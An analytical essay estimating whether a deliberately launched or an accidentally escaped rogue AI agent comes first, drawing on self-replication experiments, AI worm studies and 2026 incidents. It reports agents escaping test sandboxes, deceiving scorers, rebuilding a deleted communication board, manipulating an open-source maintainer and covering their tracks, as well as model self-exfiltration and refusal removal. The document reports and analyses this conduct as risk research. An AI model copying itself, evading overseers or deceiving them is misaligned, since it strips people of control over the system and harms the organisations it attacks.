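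The counterargument is that a capable agent supplies the competence its operator lacks. Bengio argues in the FAQ that a few people with "violent or misguided intentions" would be enough, since instructing an AI no longer takes programming skill. If the agent does the planning and the technical work, the one-in-a-thousand filter weakens or disappears, and the number of people rises from eight to thousands. Operation Snowball offers some support, since Pham judged that the agent had achieved more in two weeks than its operator could have without a team, according to Știrile ProTV.

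But the same case shows what the agent didn't supply. The operator had to assemble a custom system around the model, and then left its working directory open to the internet, which is how Malbear found it. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server too. In neither case did the AI make up for its owner's carelessness. (These may be unrepresentative, since investigators are more likely to find careless operators.)

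The reply gets stronger as agents improve. Once an agent is past the survival threshold, the launcher no longer needs to manage its money or servers. He still has to obtain a capable model, remove its refusals, start it somewhere and avoid attracting attention before the launch. His competence would matter much less than a bomb-maker's, but access to a model and the wish to release it would matter as much as ever.

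### How many people it takes

Even if almost nobody would launch an agent, somebody might, because so many people could have the chance. Suppose that *n* people have access to a capable model, and each launches it with probability *p*, independently of the others. One person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one launches is

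1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10,000 people could launch such an agent and each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of doing so, the probability of at least one launch would be about 63%. A launch can therefore be more likely than not even when almost everyone able to do it is trustworthy.

The result is very sensitive to *p*, which nobody has measured, so the figures here are illustrations, not estimates. If *p* is ten times smaller, the chance falls to about 10%. If it is ten times larger, a launch is almost certain. To calculate the wait, let *p* be each person's chance of launching in a given year, and assume it stays constant.

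| People with access | Yearly chance per person | Chance of a launch within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | nearly 100% | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 100 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 year |

The formula also assumes that people's decisions are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that launching is easy, in which case each person's probability is 0.001, and a 90% chance that some obstacle stops everyone, such as hosting companies checking what their customers run. The average probability per person is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one launch among 10,000 people drops from 63% to about 10%. Uncertainty about *p* has the same effect. If potential launchers might be either common or almost non-existent, putting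 the average into the formula overstates the risk.

Differences between individuals, by contrast, make a launch more likely. If 9,999 people would never launch and one certainly would, the average probability is again 0.0001, but a launch is certain. So the average person's restraint matters less than whether the group includes someone very likely to launch, and whether that person can get access.

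Restricting access is therefore a powerful safeguard. Bengio suggests that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. In the first example, it would leave 10 people and lower the chance of a launch from 63% to 0.1%, about 630-fold. The reduction is smaller if launchers are common. With *p* at 0.001, the same cut would lower the chance from nearly 100% to 1%, about a hundredfold.

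The plausible values of *p* depend on the agent. If it can barely keep itself running and seems harmless, people might launch it out of curiosity or for profit, and TEE_HEE and Spore.fun suggest that some would try soon after the tools allowed it. If it could obviously cause a catastrophe, most of these people would not launch it, leaving those who want the catastrophe and those who refuse to believe it could happen.

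*n* changes over time. While a frontier model stays inside a company, perhaps a few hundred people could launch it. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so per year, the first launch would take decades on average. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, someone could launch it within days at the same rate. So a willing person is likely to appear quickly only after the access lag ends.

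## How capable a launched agent must be

Even a willing person with access can't launch a rogue AI if the model isn't up to it. Being up to it involves several separate abilities, and an agent may have one without another. To stay out of everyone's reach, a launched agent has to:

1. work for long stretches with nobody correcting it
2. pay for computing power, or get hold of it some other way
3. copy itself to new machines
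4. outlast people's attempts to remove it

An agent that can do all four has reached the survival threshold. The danger threshold also requires the ability to do catastrophic harm while people try to prevent it. Researchers have tested copying much more thoroughly than survival under attack, probably because it is easy to check whether a run produced a working copy.

How much an agent needs these abilities depends on how hard people are looking for it. An agent that runs on one rented server, pays its bills and bothers nobody might last for years without copying itself. An agent that attacks hospitals would soon have police and hosting companies looking for it, and would have to be much better at copying itself and hiding.

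### What the launcher supplies

In a 2023 post, Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligent AI, discussed self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company that holds them. His rule of thumb was that you control a model if it is running on your servers. If it is running on someone else's, you can only ask the owner for help, and they may not respond. Copies are also so easy to make that you would struggle to find them all. Leike thought a model might leave because it was misaligned, or because somebody inside or outside the company told it to.

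Self-exfiltration is a large obstacle to an accidental escape from a laboratory, because the model has to get its own weights, a huge file, past the security of a company that knows what they are worth. A launcher with an open-weight model avoids this obstacle by downloading the weights and running them on a machine he chooses.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who work with the non-profit Palisade Research, draw the same contrast in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A person can deliberately deploy an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but a frontier model acting on its own initiative would first have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised equipment to run on.

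The launcher can also supply the motive, with one line of instructions. The evidence that models try to escape without being told to depends heavily on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

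The launcher can also supply money. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor that can run a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. With $50,000, one copy could therefore run for about three to six years even if it earned nothing. The agents of Spore.fun had to fund themselves with income from their tokens, and most stopped running within months. An agent that was left enough money would need only a hosting company that kept accepting its payments.

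Leike pointed out that tighter security around model weights makes escape harder, so any model that does escape will be more capable and do more harm. An agent that someone launches deliberately doesn't have to get past that security and can have any level of capability, so the first launched agent to survive could well be a weak one.

### Copying itself

In *RepliBench*, an early set of tests published by the AI Security Institute in 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up on new machines and persisting there. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks. They concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself, although the models managed many of the components and were improving rapidly. Someone who deliberately launches an agent has already done one of the four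 parts, getting the weights out.

Scores on component tasks can overstate what an agent can do. In RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, but a task counted as a success if any of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a model with only a 7% chance on each attempt would score about 50%. An agent also has to get successive steps right. With a 70% chance at each of four steps, it completes all four only 24% of the time.

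Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested the whole self-replication sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Air and colleagues note that one of the 11, built on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded 70% of the time, but that the Fudan researchers had given it direct access to the destination machine, so it did not have to break in.

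Air and colleagues added the break-in. They prompted each agent to get into a second machine and install a working model there, along with the software that turns a model into an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives the results for the first target machine, both for runs in which the model cooperated and for all runs, including refusals.

| Model | Released | Copies made, when it cooperated | Copies made, all runs |
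|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
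| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

The third column matters more for a deliberate launch, because a launcher can reword the request, as Air and colleagues did with some success, or retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. For an accident, the relevant measure is how often a model tries to copy itself without being asked, which this experiment wasn't designed to test.

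The rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, but the Claude and GPT agents were installing copies of Qwen3.5-122B, because their own weights sit on company servers. The 81% therefore measures how well a frontier model can do the copying, while the open-weight results come from agents that copied themselves. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is probably the most useful number for judging the risk of launches, since that model is free and small enough to run on a single processor. It comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

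A surviving population also needs its copies to make copies. When Air and colleagues restarted Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier agents had set up, it made a further working copy in 9% of cooperative runs at the second step and 6% at the third. If each copy got only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Agents can try more than once, though, and Qwen3.6-27B did much better. Air and colleagues started it with a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, before they stopped it.

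The machines were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, none of the defences that a company would normally run, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that an agent at large would probably struggle most to find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, but they did not test this.

### Living on other people's machines

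An agent that has no legacy, or has spent it, could steal its computing power. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, describe one they built that does this. They released it in a sealed network of 33 machines (servers, Windows computers and smart devices), which they had given weaknesses common in real companies. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, with no human intervention.

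On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. When it took over a machine with a powerful graphics processor, it installed its own model there, and copies on weaker devices used that model for their reasoning. It also read published warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended. It never used an AI company's service, so no AI company could have cut it off.

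Many of the worm's individual attacks failed. In *Import AI 467* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. A worm can still spread at that rate if nobody interrupts it. Guan and colleagues say it took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. They call the network a worst case, since every machine could reach every other. The worm exploited only publicly known kinds of weakness, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. It has never run outside the test network.

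Guan and colleagues suspect that small models did poorly in earlier hacking tests because they lacked knowledge more than reasoning ability. Their own small model did well, they think, because their software gave it the relevant facts when it needed them. If they are right, a skilled launcher can lower the survival threshold by building better software around a mediocre model. An agent that escaped by accident would have only the software it escaped with, or whatever it could write for itself. Few launchers will have the skill of a university research group, but one who does could publish the software for the rest.

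The Toronto worm still needed a proper graphics processor somewhere. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether an agent could do without one. Zhou and Freeman split a Google model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) a second, or roughly 17 words a minute. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, set up a running model on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

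Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test of copying on a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. It was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each one. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

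Zhou and Freeman write that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. This seems at odds with Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, which made working copies in a third of its cooperative runs. The results probably differ because Palisade's agents moved between servers with data-centre processors, while Anthropic's had to work through a series of simulated consumer devices.

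Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models, if they improve at their historical rate, will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". According to Tom's Hardware, the rate comes from an index of general ability, so the forecast assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's general ability would be as good at replicating. It also assumes the generous conditions of the test. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman made the break-in trivial and regard their result as an upper bound on real-world success. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that they did not show replication through commercial data centres.

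Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He also saw "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper. Anthropic does stand to gain from seeming to be at the forefront of a major technology, and it filed to sell shares to the public soon after the post appeared.

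Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Global News that the conditions were controlled, but he still found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways into devices. The experts in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* mostly accepted that small models would learn to replicate before long. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, slightly later than Anthropic. He doubts Anthropic's post was marketing and thinks AI companies are more likely worried about one another's recklessness. Michael Bailey, who has studied internet worms at Georgia Tech and elsewhere since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models, but says Anthropic's experiment was "not full propagation".

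Martin is right about what the TV boxes showed, and Zhou and Freeman concede most of it. But his charge that a vendor exaggerated doesn't apply to the Palisade and Toronto results, which came from groups that sell no models. Those results are also the stronger evidence about launched agents, since a launcher would be more likely to start on a rented processor than on TV boxes.

### Outlasting removal

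None of these experiments set an agent against people trying to delete it, so the evidence on this step is indirect. A simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose an attempt to make a new copy takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy lasts on average for time *L* before somebody removes it. Then each copy produces, over its life, about

*R* = *p* × *L* / *T*

new copies. If *R* is above 1 the population grows, and if it is below 1 the population dies out. (This assumes that there are always new machines to attack.)

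In Palisade's experiments an attempt took up to an hour, and the lowest success rate along the chain was 6%. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days before companies detect an intruder. Together these figures give an *R* of about 14, which would mean explosive spread. The worm would run out of vulnerable machines before detection stopped it, unless detection became far quicker. Transfers of more than 100 gigabytes and processors suddenly working at full power should be noticeable, though Air and colleagues point out that both are routine at companies that use AI.

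On cheap devices, setup time and removal time are much closer. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that setting up a model on a new device would take between 28 and 150 hours, depending on the model. A precedent for removal is Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that knocked large websites offline in 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, against 74% when nobody told the customers. Assuming a steady removal rate, an infection lasted about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and about 10 days without.

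Suppose half of all attempts succeed, which is a guess. With a set-up time of 28 hours, *R* is above 2 even with quarantine, and the agent spreads. With 150 hours, *R* is below 1 even without quarantine, and the agent dies out. At 90 hours, *R* is about 1.4 without quarantine and 0.7 with it, so quarantine would decide whether the agent survived. The survival threshold therefore depends on the model, the speed of the hardware, and whether internet providers are using quarantine at the time.

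An agent can avoid some of this by copying less. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that some popular agents consist of a general-purpose model plus around 50 kilobytes of text files that hold their instructions and memory. Such an agent can reproduce by copying the text and connecting it to a model that someone else runs, without moving a weight file. This makes copying trivial, but leaves the agent as dependent on its model's provider as the blockchain agents that rent theirs. Bailey similarly expects an AI botnet to put a small program on most machines and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. If only a few machines ran the model, defenders who found them could disable the rest.

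### From surviving to causing a catastrophe

Botnets of ordinary malware have survived for years without threatening civilisation. One of them, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them Android TV boxes. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that an AI worm with a fleet of that size could produce about as much model output as 40 H100s, a type of data-centre processor. At the prices in Air and colleagues, renting 40 H100s costs roughly $100 to $160 an hour. A launcher could therefore rent, for perhaps $3,000 a day, the same capacity that a worm would get by taking over, keeping and coordinating more than two million devices.

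Worms can do great damage without being intelligent. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya cost the world more than $10 billion in 2017. *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When they were asked to suppose that AI had made elite hacking tools widely available to moderately skilled people, their median estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the chance they gave of a single attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Damage on that scale would be a disaster for many people, but it would fall far short of catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity, which is Bengio's standard for a potentially rogue AI. It also wouldn't require anyone to lose control of the worm.

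Surviving also takes different skills from causing a catastrophe. Leike expected the harm from an escaped model to depend on what else it was good at. He thought it would most likely fall behind, because building better models takes huge numbers of processors and world-class researchers, and that it might settle into a niche, perhaps a criminal one, where it could earn enough to pay for its computing. AI companies seem to have become less alarmed by replication in itself. Air and colleagues say that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. Air and colleagues don't give the companies' reasons, which may have had as much to do with convenience as with evidence.

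The two thresholds conflict because the models most likely to be dangerous are large, and large models are hard to hide. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the size Palisade used, just to hold its weights. Most owners of such equipment would notice somebody else using it. Models small enough to run unnoticed on a television are, for now, too weak to get onto one by themselves. This conflict will ease if small models keep improving, and a launcher who pays for his own hardware avoids much of it.

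In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Zhou and Freeman say they are going beyond their experiments when they predict a future "awash with agents", some of them not under human control. They expect slow replicators to be a warning of faster ones that can get into better-defended machines. They are uncertain what form a replicator would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them as saying it might be a "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a strong hacker that moves quickly through data centres, or a swindler that cheats people out of computing credits. Only the second sounds close to the danger threshold.

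Leike's expectation that an escaped model would become outdated is the best reason to think that a weak rogue agent would stay weak, but it applies better to a model that escaped from a laboratory than to a launched agent running on open weights. Instead of training a better model, the launched agent could download one whenever a developer published it. Some of Palisade's agents fetched weights from a public website without any suggestion that they should. The new model might not pursue the old one's goal, but if it did, an agent launched years before it was dangerous might become dangerous simply by continuing to run and upgrading.

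## Who gets capable models first, and what happened in 2026

Someone who deliberately launches a rogue agent can start only with a model that developers have already published, and the agent can upgrade only when they publish a better one. Whether that person can act before a laboratory's own agent escapes depends on how long outsiders wait for models that laboratories already have, and on how often laboratories lose control of their agents. Events in 2026 provided evidence on both.

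### How the lag ends

The lag usually ends when a developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the frontier of some months earlier. The safeguards in such a model hardly delay a launcher. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compares open and closed models. When the model occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers simply asked again.

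GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, refused even less. When the security firm Irregular asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks, it refused none and completed three, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by altering it with a technique called "abliteration", and that it could still do most of its normal work.

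The launcher also needs hardware. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match frontier models within a year. A launcher working from home may therefore have to wait several months longer than one who can rent a data-centre machine.

Some developers are also becoming less open. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. A licence won't stop someone who wants to release a rogue AI and can download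 the weights. Meta's switch from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark is an obstacle, because Muse Spark's weights can't be downloaded.

Theft could end the lag much sooner. In *Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario with forecasts, China steals a frontier model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and the US government responds by sending its own copies out on cyber operations. Some copies rent computing power. Staff at a cloud company notice the unusually large model on their machines, copy its weights and sell access on the dark web. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can get the model. China doesn't launch rogue copies for fun in this story, and people who might do so get the model only because the stolen and deployed copies keep leaking. A real government that stole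 a model might guard it as closely as the company had.

An employee with access to the weights could launch an agent on the day it became capable, but so few employees have that access that it could still be a long time before one was willing to.

Renting looks like the easiest route, since customers can use a company's model as soon as it goes on sale and may find a way past its safeguards. But the company can still cut them off, so a rented model is more useful for preparing a launch than for running the launched agent. A launcher could use the rented frontier model for the difficult first steps by having it install copies of an open-weight model on other machines, as Claude agents did in Palisade's experiments.

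### How long it lasts

The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leading models were as capable as the trailing models are now. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing models will take to reach today's frontier. Whether launch or accident comes first depends on the forward-looking gap, because that is how long launchers will have to wait after a company's model crosses the threshold. Almost all published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

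In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general ability, compared with the three months it had estimated in October 2025. The gap in ability was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using a different general index. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

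Hacking ability matters more for an agent that must break into machines, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones there. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and a model released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In unpublished tests from 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months. In October, Barry used Epoch's hacking index to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

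| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

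Particular skills can spread to open models faster than average. AISI warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made by April. On at least one test, the open model GLM-5.3 repeated it four months later. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which published the comparison, has a commercial interest in making open rivals look dangerous, but the test came from Carnegie Mellon University.

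The true lag may be longer than these figures. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score in private long before they release the model. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and so exaggerate the gap. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

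The lag at release also understates how long a launcher must wait for a given ability. Suppose closed models pass the danger threshold in May, and the best open model released in July falls just short of it. The next open model comes out in November and matches a closed model from September. Its lag at release is two months, but the launcher has waited six months since closed models passed the threshold.

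The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open models, could fall up to nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and American companies had made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading closed model scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

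Companies also now have capabilities that they don't sell. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes IM1, an OpenAI research prototype that the public could not use and that was mainly responsible for the year's most serious incident. The models that companies do sell have filters, which AISI had to have switched off to find out how well the models could hack. If a company uses a model privately for three months before selling it, and open models match it four months after that, open models are seven months behind the company's first private use.

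### A simple race

Suppose a company's private model crosses the survival threshold on day zero. From then on, accidents, in which an agent escapes and nobody can stop it, happen at a constant rate of μ a month. Launches happen at a constant rate of λ a month, but only after the lag of *L* months.

For a launch to come first, there must be no accident during the lag, which has probability e^(−μ*L*). After that, either could happen. When two events occur at random at constant rates, the chance that one comes before the other is its share of the combined rate, so the launch wins with probability λ/(λ + μ). Multiplying the two gives

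P(launch first) = e^(−μ*L*) × λ/(λ + μ)

The table assumes one launch a month after the lag ends. A million people would produce that rate if each had about a one in 83,000 chance of launching an agent each year.

| Lag | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% | 77% |
| 4 months | 95% | 78% | 23% |
| 7 months | 92% | 67% | 9% |
| 12 months | 88% | 52% | 2% |

With a four-month lag, the two routes are equally likely to come first when μ is about 0.14, or a 13% chance of an accident each month. Eagerness to launch does little to offset a high accident rate. Even if someone launched an agent the moment the lag ended, the launch would come first only 82% of the time with μ at 0.05, and 30% with μ at 0.3. Reluctance to launch changes the odds more. At one launch every ten months, those figures fall to 55% and 8%.

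All of these rates are made up, and the model leaves out several things that could change the answer.

The model's biggest omission is probably that an agent in a laboratory must first escape. The model instead starts both routes at the same capability. If escaping takes two months' more progress than surviving, accidents start two months later and the effective lag drops from four months to two. With μ at 0.3, this raises the chance that a launch comes first from 23% to 42%. If escaping takes four months' more progress, the effective lag is zero.

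The model also has only one accident rate, although accidents should become more common once the weights are public, because thousands of careless people would be running the same AI without a laboratory's precautions. Suppose μ is 0.05 inside laboratories, but after release careless users cause one accident a month, as many as the launchers. The chance of a launch coming first then falls from 78% to 40%. Someone who trusts laboratories and distrusts everybody else should therefore expect the first rogue AI to follow an open release, but needn't expect anyone to have launched it on purpose.

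Theft and insiders let launches happen during the lag. If they caused launches at a rate of 0.02 a month, the 23% would rise only to about 26%. A small leak therefore doesn't matter much, but a large one might, because the lag ends once thousands of people have a stolen model.

The rates would also change over time. Companies run more agents as the agents improve, which should raise μ, and they fix the holes that earlier incidents revealed, which should lower it. For someone who can't decide between 0.05 and 0.3, putting the average rate into the formula gives 42%, which is too low. If the two rates are equally likely, the right answer is the average of their results, 78% and 23%, or about 51%.

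### What the laboratories' agents did

The incidents of 2026 are the best available evidence about μ, though none produced the kind of accident μ counts. The table lists the main incidents.

| Date | Model | Intended task | System reached | Did the agents persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Hacking tests, on the internet by mistake | Three real organisations | No sign of it |
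| June | An OpenAI agent | Unclear | Non-public data in Australia's Medicare system, reportedly | Australia announced a forensic investigation |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal hacking tests | Dozens of Hugging Face servers | Undetected by OpenAI until 19 July; rebuilt their message board after OpenAI deleted it |
| Reported in August | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | A hacking challenge at AISI | Real people, including a maintainer of open-source software | Left accounts and files that later agents could reuse |
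| Disclosed in August | A Meta model | A test, on the internet by mistake | Another company's system | No sign of it |
| 20 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the testers | Finding answers to maths problems that didn't exist | Epoch AI's live website, which they probed | Found the site again after the testers substituted a copy |

The July incident went furthest. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that the agents found a way to communicate through an internal software service, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet. They collected exposed passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and used them to get into its systems. IBTimes UK reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. Hugging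 Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything unusual on its own side.

Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research counted 1,206 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages on the unauthorised board, and estimated that about 700 joined the attack. Some made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. AND Magazine notes that this deception was aimed at the automated scorer, so the agents were trying to pass the test. The deception doesn't show that they wanted to be free, but anyone trying to stop them would still have had to see through it.

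Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) adds that OpenAI rebuilt the internal service, revoked the agents' credentials and deleted the board, but the agents made another board by a different method and carried on. They ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could have switched them off once it understood what was happening. The attack was not discovered until six days after it ended, which is worrying because Palisade's test agent, on deliberately weak machines, needed less than three hours to spread across three more countries.

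AISI's case involved fewer agents but more manipulation. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 researched the volunteers who maintained a piece of open-source software, invented online identities and pressed one of them to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off their safety filters, so this was not a breakout.

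The October incident came from Trajectory Labs, a research company studying how agents behave when a task has no solution. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report, the company told about 40 agents to get the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. The agents searched Epoch's website for administrators' passwords and posed as staff. In three hours they sent more than 36,000 requests to a test page Epoch had set up for them. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch, found the real server's address and went back. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

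Evidence on the other cases is thinner. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the Anthropic breaches, and Scientific American covers the Meta one. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, relaying Science Focus, mentions the Medicare incident only briefly. It also quotes David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led a team at Anthropic. He claims that OpenAI gave the outside investigators only limited access and that other incidents never became public. If he is right, the table understates how often such incidents occur.

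### Did the agents only do as they were told?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to treating these incidents as AI going rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that technically meet a goal but defeat its purpose. Like the law scholar who insists that only humans go rogue, she thinks talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents. She thinks people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm are a more immediate danger.

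Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, replied that the agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. Several companies have the same problem. "The labs have multibillion-dollar incentives to not make the models like this," he said, but they still hadn't fixed it.

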